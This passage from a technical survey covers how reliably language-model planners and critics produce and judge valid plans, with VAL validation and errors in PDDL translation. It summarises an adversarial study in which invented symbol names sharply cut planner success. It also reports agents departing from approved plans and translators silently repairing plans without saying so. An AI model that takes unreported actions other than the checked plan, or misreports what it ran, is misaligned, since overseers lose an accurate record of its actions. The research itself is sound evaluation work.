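| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
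| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Its reasoning traces show that it often recognised the familiar domain behind the random strings, for example identifying Sokoban from the way boxes move on a grid. But this does not explain its success, because the model lost only seven tasks in total in the four domains it never identified.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated the effect of names from the difficulty of the task. They replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens, which left the possible states, the valid plans and the length of the shortest plan unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names and 40% with every name replaced. The estimates are rough because there were only 40 tasks,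 but the overall drop is large.

They also found that a task's structural difficulty is easy to estimate. A decades-old planning heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring everything that actions delete, ranked tasks by the length of their shortest plan almost perfectly (mean rank correlation of 0.93). But structural difficulty is not enough to predict whether a language model will solve a task. When Debnath and colleagues used other structural scores to decide which tasks to give to Qwen and which to a planner, between 23% and 73% of the tasks got a valid plan, although the planner alone would have solved them all. After they calibrated the best score on 140 of Qwen's successes and failures, that share reached 99% to 100%. They did not try the old heuristic in this role, but a rule such as "check only the long plans" would probably miss many invalid ones.

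Names chosen to mislead can make a model's plans fail much more often than random names do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. When the task was to pick up a key and open a locked door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the invented names. The invented names also cut the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 93% to 16%. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task was still solvable.

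Even with up to three attempts and a verifier's feedback after each failure, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85% to 27% on the key task and from 92% to 76% in Blocksworld. These tests were designed as worst cases and are no guide to ordinary use. In the simplest task, which is to reach a given object, DeepSeek-R1 could work out what most of the invented names meant when asked, and it usually solved the task after translating them back. When it had to plan with the invented names directly, it seems to have questioned its reasoning less in the cases where they misled it. Its reasoning contained about 4 self-correcting words such as "wait" in those cases, compared with about 34 when the names did not mislead it.

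### Whether models notice their mistakes

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that checking a plan may be as hard for a language model as finding one, if the model judges plans by their resemblance to text it has seen. The hope that models could catch their own errors relied on checking being easier, which they object is a fact about algorithms.

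*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) was the first direct test. GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld tasks, and a separate GPT-4 prompt judged each plan and gave feedback until it approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. This setup solved 55 tasks, compared with 40 for a single attempt and 88 with VAL as the judge. GPT-4 approved 92 of the final plans, but 38 of those, about two in five, were invalid.

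GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. This figure overstates how often GPT-4 approved invalid plans, because the loop stops at the first approval and most of the invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected never became final plans. In later experiments by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, GPT-4 judged a fixed set of 500 Blocksworld plans and approved only 19% of the invalid ones. But a loop gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If each invalid plan has a 19% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of five in a row is approved is 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65%.

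GPT-4 could also reject correct answers. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested it on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 networks in a single attempt, but only 1 when it criticised and revised its own answers. At some point in this process it produced a correct colouring for 40 of the networks, but it recognised none of them as correct. In 39 cases it wrongly claimed that two points were connected and had the same colour, then replaced the correct colouring with a wrong one.

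The 2024 experiments covered both kinds of error. Besides Blocksworld and graph colouring, they included Mystery Blocksworld and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24.

| | One attempt | Self-critique | 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier picks | Invalid answers GPT-4 approved | Valid answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 10% | 21% |
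| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 97% |

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 judged 80% of plans correctly because it rejected nearly all of them and most were invalid. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a critic can tell valid plans from invalid ones.

The column for fresh attempts shows that much of the gain from a critic loop can come from trying again, as long as something reliable picks out the right answer. Feedback from a sound verifier added little except in Blocksworld, where it raised the result to 87%. Experiments that credit a loop's success to its feedback therefore need to compare the loop with plain retrying. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), a study of how models repair plans for railway puzzles, makes this comparison and repeats the earlier finding that self-critique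 is unreliable and that most of the gain comes from a sound external verifier.

### Self-critique that works

That finding is now too general. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from self-critique with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The prompt included the domain file and told the model to check each action in text as VAL does, by looking up the preconditions, deciding whether they hold, and writing out the resulting state.

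| | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

For the smaller Blocksworld tasks and for Mystery Blocksworld, the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict stood. The same method, without voting, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld tasks and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. It did not help the much smaller Gemma 2 27B in Blocksworld.

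Most of the improvement came from the instructions in the critique prompt. On a separate set of tasks with 3 to 7 blocks, self-critique with the full prompt raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. Success fell to 74.4% when Bohnet and colleagues left out the domain file, and to 64% when they also left out the three-step procedure. When they removed the request to verify each action as well, success was 57.5%, barely higher than without self-critique. The prompts in the 2023 experiments described the domain but let GPT-4 give its verdict and feedback in any form, which may be part of the reason they failed.

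Models can also learn this kind of checking in training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to reason explicitly about whether each action is applicable, and reports that up to 94% of the plans the model writes in standard domains are valid. However, this figure doesn't measure how reliably the model judges plans.

Self-critique can now repair plans. But when Bohnet and colleagues examined the remaining errors of judgement, nearly all were invalid plans that the model had approved, which is the kind of error a user most needs a check to prevent. The best results also depend on a domain file in the prompt, and anyone who has that file and a plan in PDDL can run VAL, which makes no such errors and needs no model calls. Self-critique seems most useful where nobody has written a planning model. The 74.4% result suggests that it can still help there, although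 the model in that test had the domain file when it wrote the plan.

### Agents with a chance to check

An agent that acts in an environment can also catch mistakes by looking at the current state before each action. In their October 2026 experiments, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether agents do this. They wrote ten tasks in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics, the server domain and a hospital domain in which the agent assigns patients to beds. Two tasks in each domain had no solution. They gave the language models only an English description and used a hidden PDDL model to check whether each action was applicable and whether the plan reached the goal.

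Offline, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. The researchers compared six ways of prompting it:

- asking directly for the plan;
- chain-of-thought prompting;
- Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a list of subgoals first;
- Step-Back, which asks for the constraints first;
- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises a draft, here looking only for mechanical errors such as unknown names;
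- Tree of Thoughts, which extends several partial plans and keeps those the model scores highest.

Online, the model used some tool calls to inspect the state and others to change it, and an inapplicable action ended the episode. The three agent designs were ReAct, one that added written lessons from badly formed calls (Reflexion), and one that added a critic that had to approve each action. With four models, there were 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes in total.

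| | Best offline result | Best online result | Unsolvable tasks recognised, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 of 90 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 of 90 |

The success rates cover the 40 solvable tasks. The best offline result came from GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting. With 40 tasks, only a gap of 25 percentage points or more would have been statistically reliable, and no difference between prompting methods was that large. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly and did worse for three of the four models.

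Every model did worse online, which is strange because acting should never be harder than planning in advance. An online agent can make four calls to read the objects, the starting state, the goal and the rules, and then write a whole plan as an offline model would. It can then carry out the plan's *n* steps and make a final call to report that it has finished. If *n* + 5 calls fit the budget, it succeeds whenever the offline plan would have. The budget was three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20 calls. A task whose shortest plan has 14 steps therefore allows 42 calls and needs only 19. Every successful offline plan fitted within the limit, so the environment did not cause the gap.

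The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. About two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended with an inapplicable action. Inspecting so rarely explains why the agents gained nothing from being online, but not why they did worse than an offline model, which cannot inspect the state at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan.

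Adding a critic, which was the same model reading the same history with no tools of its own, did not help. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of the episodes with the critic and 67% without it. The critic also rejected so many proposals that 15% of episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct. The researchers conclude that a validator should intercept inapplicable actions before the agent carries them out, but they did not test whether agents would recover after such a rejection.

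All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations before the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers avoided reasoning models because the methods they were testing were meant for models without that training. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved about ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o. Current models would therefore probably achieve far higher success rates than those above, but it is less clear whether current agents would inspect the state more often.

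### Tasks that have no solution

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included unsolvable tasks, for which the right answer is that no plan exists. These were small variations on solvable tasks, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck had been removed, or a tower whose blocks would have to rest on each other in a circle. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from a single task, in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. The agents with a critic did not recognise any of the unsolvable tasks.

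The models made the opposite mistake, labelling a solvable task impossible, in only one of 1,440 episodes. o1-preview made it more often. It identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks, but when Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, it identified only 16% and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

A validator such as VAL cannot catch an agent that gives up on a solvable problem, because there is no plan to check. Only a planner or solver could catch that mistake. This is a gap in the usual case for an external verifier, which is mostly about plans that look right but are wrong.

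### Whether stronger models still need a verifier

One objection is that the evidence comes mostly from weak models, and that a good enough planner hardly needs checking. The results of *Verify2Act* (2026) partly support this. In its robot tasks, the model alone proposed a correct plan in 93% of episodes, which left a verifier little room to improve the plans.

An external verifier can also be useless if it is inaccurate. The verifier in *Verify2Act* uses a learned model to predict a plan's effects. With one such model, approved plans succeeded 59% of the time, while plans that the robot carried out without approval succeeded 67% of the time. An external verifier needs to be accurate and to make different errors from the planner.

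*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) tested agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini on 260 itinerary requests. The agents exceeded the budget in 15% to 30% of cases and broke a rule they had been shown in another 8% to 13%. A system that released plans only after an external check did neither. But a verifier that used the same sample of data as the agent reduced overspending by at most two percentage points, because a plan chosen for looking cheap in that sample still looks cheap when checked against it.

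The effect of a better planner can be worked out. Let *p* be the share of proposed plans that are valid, *a* the share of invalid plans that the critic approves, and *r* the share of valid plans that it rejects. Among the approved plans, the share that are valid is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

As a critic in Blocksworld, GPT-4 approved about 19% of invalid plans (*a*) and rejected about 15% of valid ones (*r*). At these error rates, if 40% of the proposed plans are valid, as with GPT-4, about 75% of the approved plans are valid. If 97.8% are valid, as with o1-preview, the figure rises to 99.5%, so even a mediocre critic looks good when the planner is strong. However, the calculation probably overstates how well self-critique works, because it assumes that a model is as likely to catch its own mistakes as another planner's. A model that wrote a bad plan because it misread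 a rule may misread the rule again when it checks the plan.

The best answer to the reply is that with a sound validator, *a* is zero, so every approved plan is valid, however good or bad the planner is. A success rate describes a collection of plans, but a user usually has to decide about one. If 97.8% of plans are valid, about one in 45 is not, and the user can't tell which from the percentage. If an agent carries out 100 such plans, each with the same independent chance of being valid, the chance that all of them are valid is only 11%.

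The success rate also depends on the tasks. o1-preview solved 97.8% of small Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, but only 37.3% with random names and even fewer when the plans were long. Someone with a new task cannot easily tell which rate applies.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends mostly on how much work it takes to write the planning model, since running a validator takes almost none. A 2% chance of an invalid plan may justify that work for switching off servers, but perhaps not for a weekend trip. Mistakes in the planning model also matter more when the language model plans better. If only one proposed plan in 45 is invalid, even a small error in the domain file could cause more wrong verdicts than there are invalid plans.

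## What must hold for a validated plan to be correct

A sound validator never approves an invalid plan, but validity only relates a plan to two PDDL files. Users want a correct plan, one that does what they asked in the real environment. Kambhampati and colleagues word this carefully when they write that a plan accepted by VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". Getting from "the validator accepted this plan" to "this plan will work" takes five premises:

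1. The validator has no bug that affects its verdict.
2. The domain file describes the real actions.
3. The problem file describes the real situation and the user's goal.
4. The formal plan that the validator checks means the same as the agent's plan.
5. The agent carries out that plan.

Together, these premises are enough for the plan to be correct. Because the formal plan is valid and the two files match the world, its actions reach the goal in the world, and the agent takes those same actions. The premises about the files include the assumptions of classical planning, such as predictable outcomes and no interference from anyone else.

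If a premise fails, the validator's approval no longer guarantees that the plan is correct. The plan may still work, for example if the files are wrong only about a block that it never touches. An error in the formal version can make the validator accept an incorrect plan (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

### Bugs in the validator

VAL has had bugs that led to wrong verdicts. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it could treat two different facts as the same when checking a precondition. If an action required (P OA OB), VAL accepted the action in a state that contained only (P O AOB), because the two facts are identical without their spaces. The researchers used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL reported as valid. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that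 contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 tasks from past planning competitions. The wrong verdicts never occurred on the competition tasks, so testing on those tasks would not have exposed them.

Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs and built a validator that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They defined a valid plan in logic, using 50 lines compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. They proved that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the files are well formed and the plan meets the definition. The validator runs about as fast as VAL. The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the PDDL files, or the command-line interface.

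Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, did the same for plans whose actions take time and can overlap. Their validator gave the same results as VAL on every test plan and never took more than a second. It also doesn't require the user to set a minimum time gap between actions, which makes VAL reject valid plans if set too high. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends this work to verifying that a temporal task has no plan.

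The two verified validators are available on a website, *PDDL Plan Validator*, but they cover only parts of PDDL. Neither handles quantities that rise and fall during a plan, so neither could check the server task of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose model tracks each server's load as a number. For a task like Blocksworld, however, anyone who doubts VAL can also run a verified validator. This makes the premise about the validator the easiest of the five to secure. The files are much harder to get right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, concludes that the bottleneck is specification, which means stating formally what people want.

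### A deleted precondition

The five-block task shows how small an error in the domain file can be. Suppose the file's author forgets to require that the target block of a *stack* be clear. GPT-4's bad plan then no longer fails at its eighth action, (stack b2 b5), but runs to the end and leaves this state:

```
(on-table b5) (on b3 b5) (clear b3)
(on b2 b5) (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (clear b4)
(arm-empty)
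```

All three goal facts hold, so VAL reports that the plan is valid. Two blocks now rest directly on b5, which the original task forbids. But a state is only a set of facts, and nothing in the altered file rules out this set. The real arm would still fail at the eighth action, so VAL's result is a false acceptance.

The same error affects a planner even more. The shortest correct plan has twelve actions, but the altered file allows one with ten. It moves b5 and b3 as before, stacks b4 on b1 while b2 is still there, then moves b2 from b1 to the table. Removing b2 makes b1 count as clear, although b4 is on it, so the arm can pick up b1 and stack it on b2. Every goal fact is then true. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan would therefore never return a correct plan from this file. More generally, a search for the shortest plan tends to find gaps in the rules, because a forbidden shortcut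 usually takes fewer actions than the proper route.

### A missing fact

The problem file can cause the opposite error. Take the file that GPT-4 wrote for Liu and colleagues without a worked example, and suppose its only remaining error is the missing fact that b1 is on the table. The planner's good twelve-action plan then passes its first eight actions and fails at the ninth:

```
9  (pickup b1)
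   unsatisfied precondition: (on-table b1)
   advice: set (on-table b1) to true
```

No other plan can succeed either. The arm can lift a block only from the table or from another block, and in this file b1 is on neither. A planner would report that the task has no solution, and a critic loop would wrongly reject every proposal until it ran out of rounds.

A false rejection comes with a message that a person can check against the actual scene, such as that b1 is not on the table, but a false acceptance looks the same as a true one. The message helps less when only a language model in a critic loop receives it, because the loop treats the files as correct and prompts the model for a different plan.

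### Which errors cause which mistake

When preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, as in the definition given earlier, errors that make the model more permissive can cause false acceptances but never false rejections. These errors omit a precondition, a goal fact or a fact that an action deletes, or they add a starting fact or a fact that an action makes true.

This follows from comparing the same plan's execution in the correct model and the permissive one. If the permissive model's state contains every fact in the correct model's state, it still does after the next action, because the permissive version of that action adds every fact the correct version adds and deletes only facts the correct version deletes. The permissive state therefore satisfies every precondition and goal fact that the correct state satisfies, so any plan that is valid in the correct model is also valid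 in the permissive one. The reverse changes make the model stricter, and by the same argument they can cause only false rejections.

The rule also covers errors in the goal. If the problem file leaves out the goal that b4 should be on b1, the first ten actions of the good plan pass the check even though b4 is still on the table. Many errors are mixed, such as writing b3 for b4 in a starting fact. This removes a true fact and adds a false one, so some incorrect plans may pass while some correct ones fail.

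A planner cannot catch permissive errors, because they make a task easier to solve. Silveira and Martins (2026) point out in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that a problem file can parse and have a solution while misstating the starting situation, the goal, the objects or the quantity to minimise. Laule and colleagues found many plans that were valid only according to the files. When DeepSeek v4 Flash wrote both files, 104 tasks yielded a plan, and 9 of those plans failed in the separate environment. With Qwen 3.6 35B, 49 of 60 plans failed. A few of these failures may have come from translating the plans for the environment.

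### What gets lost when a plan becomes formal

VAL accepts only PDDL, so something must first translate the agent's English plan into PDDL actions. Checking the translation's syntax does not show that it preserves the plan's meaning. In the travel system of Gundawar and colleagues, a language model translated the written itinerary into JSON, and the critics checked only the JSON. If the model had entered a cheaper hotel than the one in the itinerary, the format critic would not have caught the error, and the budget critic would have approved the wrong price.

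The steps of a written plan may be too coarse for the model. "Move b2 from b1 to b5" has one obvious translation, an unstack followed by a stack. But a plan to clear everything off b1, with b3 going on b5, and then put b1 on b2 and b4 on b1 doesn't specify where b2 goes when b1 is cleared. If the translator puts b2 on the table, the plan is valid. If it puts b2 on b4, the plan fails, because b4 ends up under b2 and b1, where the arm can't pick it up. By choosing the table, the translator has done part of the planning. Validating the translated plan with VAL then shows that one way of carrying out the coarse plan works, but the agent may choose another.

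An agent may also use an object that the problem file does not list, such as a tray for setting b2 aside. The translator could refuse the step, leave it out or replace the tray with the table. Refusing is safest, because with the other two choices the validator checks a plan that the agent did not propose. However, refusing causes a false rejection if the tray does exist.

Some tool calls have no counterpart in the domain file. This is harmless only if the call reads information without changing the state. If an agent restarts the first server halfway through the plan and the domain file has no restart action, the validator computes every later state as if the restart had never happened.

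Even when each tool call has a matching PDDL action, the two may take different parameters. In the environments that Laule and colleagues used, a call to move a robot requires only the destination, while a PDDL action for the same move often includes the starting place too. A translator from tool calls to PDDL must then infer the starting place from the earlier steps.

### Silent repair

A translation error is most misleading when it improves the plan. Suppose a language model translates GPT-4's six moves while following the rule that a block can carry only one other block. The fourth move is "move b2 from b1 to b5", but b3 is already on b5, so the model writes (unstack b2 b1) and (putdown b2). It translates the other five moves literally. The result is the planner's twelve-action plan, which VAL correctly accepts. But the agent follows its original text and tries to put b2 on b5.

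*LeanSide* (2026) measured this kind of error in a related field. The system translates students' written proofs, one step at a time, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The formal version did not compile with the mistake in it, so the system revised it until it compiled, which removed the mistake.

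A plan translator that retries until its output passes a syntax check could do the same. In *LeanSide*, translation was about ten times as likely to go wrong on an incorrect step as on a correct one. If the same is true of plans, translation fails most often on the plans that most need checking. An overall accuracy figure hides this because most steps are correct.

Tests of plan translators can easily miss silent repair, in which the translator corrects a plan's errors without reporting them. Laule and colleagues used a language model to convert PDDL plans into the action names of their environments, and tested it on plans generated from the original, correct PDDL files. After conversion, 98.1% of the plans solved their tasks, which is good evidence that the translator rarely damages a correct plan. But a translator that replaced every plan with a correct one would have scored 100%. A test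 for silent repair would have to start from plans with known errors and count how many remain after conversion.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) did include invalid plans. A language model translated a task description and a plan from English into a formal model, and a program called a model checker tested whether the plan reached the goal. With GPT-5 as the translator, 99.4% of the plans that passed were valid, and the system passed 93.3% of all valid plans. These figures exclude the 6.9% of cases in which errors in the formal model prevented a verdict. The translator must rarely have silently repaired invalid plans, or more of them would have passed. However, the descriptions gave each action's preconditions and effects, and the plans listed the actions one by one, so there were no coarse steps to interpret.

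A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the translation was faithful. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. When they asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% when the plans were translated and model-checked. On plans as easy as these, translation introduced more errors than the model checker removed.

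### What the agent actually does

A validator's approval covers only the plan it checked, so it guarantees nothing if the agent does something else. Suppose the agent is following the good five-block plan and has just lifted b2, which should go on the table. If it puts b2 on b3 instead, the remaining actions still work and build a single tower that satisfies the goal. If it puts b2 on b4, the plan fails three actions later, when the arm has to pick up b4.

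Agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each of three open models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary ReAct agent using the same model. On benchmarks for household tasks, website actions and programming, the agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On WebArena, another web benchmark, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the first three benchmarks, they kept to plans of more than ten steps in at most 11% of runs, though some of these figures are based on few plans.

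Even these rates are based on a looser criterion than a validator's. Oota and colleagues counted a plan as followed even if the agent took other actions between its steps, but a single extra action can remove a precondition of a later step.

Agents can also depart from plans that people write for them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent, most of them with a plan in the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or changed their order. Nothing in the system enforces the plan, and the researchers suggest that its influence may fade as error messages and file contents fill the model's context. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations and helped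 the agents fix more bugs.

Some of these departures may be sensible. An agent that discovers an error in the planning model should not follow the plan blindly, but its new plan needs checking because the old approval no longer applies.

### Safeguards against checking the wrong plan

The surest way to avoid translation errors is not to use a translator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the language models the exact names of all actions and objects and required them to use those names in their plans. A program could then read each plan directly, and a plan with an unknown object counted as malformed. When an online agent made a malformed call, the environment returned an error and left the state unchanged, so the agent could correct itself. This prevents a translator from silently repairing a plan, but the agent has to plan at the planning model's level of detail, and a good plan that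 uses different names fails.

A fixed template, like the one that turned GPT-4's Blocksworld plans into PDDL in the 2023 experiments, can translate ordinary sentences that follow a known pattern. It always translates the same sentence into the same action, whether or not that action is applicable, so it cannot repair a plan.

When a plan has to be written in free-form English, a system can check its translation by turning the formal plan back into English and comparing it with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) traces a mismatch to a single translation step and repairs only that step. The comparison is difficult because no procedure can decide for certain whether one ordinary text supports another. Comparing two formal versions is exact, but it can miss a correction that the first translation made silently. For example, if the first translation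 corrected the plan by putting b2 on the table, translating it into English and back into PDDL produces (putdown b2) again, so the two formal versions match.

A stronger safeguard is to have a program execute the formal plan that the validator checked, rather than the agent's text. If the translator repaired the plan, the robot then carries out the repaired version. Differences between the formal plan and the agent's text do no harm in this case, provided that the files are right and the user cares only about the goal as written. A user who approved the original text should see the new version before anything runs. The system still has to turn formal actions into tool calls, preferably by fixed rules, because a language model could introduce errors here too.

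Oota and colleagues tested programs that enforce the structure of a plan. In one design, the agent writes a complete plan and follows it without revision. In another, it tries several plans and keeps the most promising result. Such programs raised success on household tasks from 48% to 92% and on programming tasks from 36% to 44%. The household tasks benefited most from trying several plans, so keeping to a plan does not explain the whole gain.

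A validator can also check each tool call immediately before it runs, as in the server environment described earlier. This works even when the agent changes its plan, because the checked call is the one that runs. However, it cannot detect that the agent is heading for a dead end. With GPT-4's bad plan, it would allow seven actions and stop the eighth, leaving the arm holding b2. The agent can then put the block down, but if an earlier call had deleted a file or sent a payment, stopping later might be of little use. Checking the whole plan first and then each call before it runs handles both dead ends and changes of plan.

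### How much an acceptance is worth

An invented example shows how errors in the planning files affect the value of a check. Suppose the files are faithful for 80% of tasks, and for those tasks the validator accepts every correct plan and no incorrect ones. For the other 20%, the files are wrong, and the validator accepts half of the correct plans and 30% of the incorrect ones. Assume the validator has no bugs, the translation of the plan is faithful, and the agent follows the plan.

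If a share *p* of proposals is correct, the share of correct plans among those accepted at the first attempt is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*))

A correct plan passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and an incorrect plan passes with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The table gives the results for 1,000 tasks, including a version in which the system makes independent proposals for each task until one passes.

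| | 60% of proposals correct, one attempt | 10% correct, one attempt | 10% correct, repeated until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 564 | 144 | 1,000 |
| of which correct | 540 | 90 | 831 |
| of which incorrect | 24 | 54 | 169 |
| Share correct | 96% | 62.5% | 83% |

An accepted plan from the better proposer is almost certainly correct, but more than a third of accepted plans from the weaker one are wrong, even though the files and the validator are the same. The weaker proposer produces nine incorrect plans for every correct one, so even a small chance of accepting an incorrect plan can make a large share of the accepted plans wrong.

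The last two columns differ because unfaithful models accept a larger share of proposals. When 10% of proposals are correct, a faithful model accepts 10% of them, while an unfaithful one accepts 32% (5% correct and 27% incorrect). After one attempt, 80 of the 144 accepted plans come from faithful models and 64 from unfaithful ones, so unfaithful models cover only 20% of the tasks but supply 44% of the accepted plans. With repetition, every task eventually gets one accepted plan, so unfaithful models supply only 20%. All 800 plans from faithful models are correct, along with about 31 of the other 200.

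Repetition therefore raises the share of correct plans, but it also triples the number of incorrect ones, from 54 to 169. A user who would rather have no plan than a wrong one may prefer to stop after one attempt. When 60% of proposals are correct, repetition instead lowers the share slightly, from 96% to 94%, because unfaithful models then accept fewer proposals than faithful ones do.

Real critic loops also send feedback to the language model, so its proposals are not independent. If the files are wrong, this feedback pushes the language model towards plans that satisfy the wrong rules, and the share of incorrect plans that pass could rise well above 30%.

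The assumption that 80% of the files are faithful may also be optimistic. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which at most about a third of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. If only 30% of the files in this example were faithful, repeating until a plan passed would give a correct plan about 41% of the time.

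## Errors in translating the task

The 80% share of faithful planning files in the example above was an assumption. Errors are most likely in the problem file, because a language model has to write a new one for every task. The success rate depends on the model, the wording of the request and the formal language. It is also hard to measure, because a file can describe the wrong task and still pass every test that planning software provides.

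### Four properties of a problem file

A problem file written by a language model can have any of these properties:

1. It parses, meaning that a program can read it as PDDL.
2. It has a solution, so a planner can find a plan for it.
3. The plan is valid, so VAL accepts it.
4. It describes the task the user had in mind.

Only the last of these is faithfulness. Planners and validators can establish the other three, but their only inputs are the domain file, the problem file and, for a validator, the plan, so they cannot check whether the file matches the user's request.

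Suppose a user asks for the five-block task, with b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. The language model writes a file with the right starting tower, but the only goal in it is that b5 is on the table. The file parses, and a planner solves it in two actions, by lifting b5 off b3 and putting it down. VAL confirms that this plan is valid, although it achieves none of the three goals the user asked for.

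Checking a plan's validity adds very little once a planner has found the plan. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on hundreds of generated files. In every run, the share of files for which the planner found a plan equaled the share for which VAL accepted one. Running VAL protects against a bug in the planner but gives no evidence about whether the translation is correct.

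### Testing whether two files describe the same task

To measure faithfulness, researchers compare the generated problem file with a reference file known to be correct. Two files can describe the same problem but name the objects differently, list the facts in a different order, or leave out goal facts that follow from the others, so comparing their text is unreliable. Zuo and colleagues built their benchmark, Planetarium, around an algorithm that allows for these differences. The algorithm assumes that both problem files belong to the same domain file.

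Here is a small example with three blocks, in simplified notation:

```
REFERENCE
start: (on a c) (on-table c) (on-table b)
       (clear a) (clear b) (arm-empty)
goal:  (on a b) (on b c)

GENERATED
start: (on x z) (on-table z) (on-table y)
       (clear x) (clear y) (arm-empty)
goal:  (on x y) (on y z) (on-table z) (clear x) (arm-empty)
```

The algorithm first turns each file into a graph. Every object and every fact becomes a point, and lines connect each fact to its objects. Labels on the lines record the kind of fact, the object's position in it (so that "a on b" differs from "b on a"), and whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal.

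Next, the algorithm adds to each goal every fact that is true in all the reachable states that satisfy the goal. Here the reference goal has two facts and the generated goal has five, but the extra three follow from the other two. If a is on b and b is on c, then c must be on the table, nothing can be on a, and no block is left for the arm to hold. The algorithm therefore adds (on-table c), (clear a) and (arm-empty) to the reference goal.

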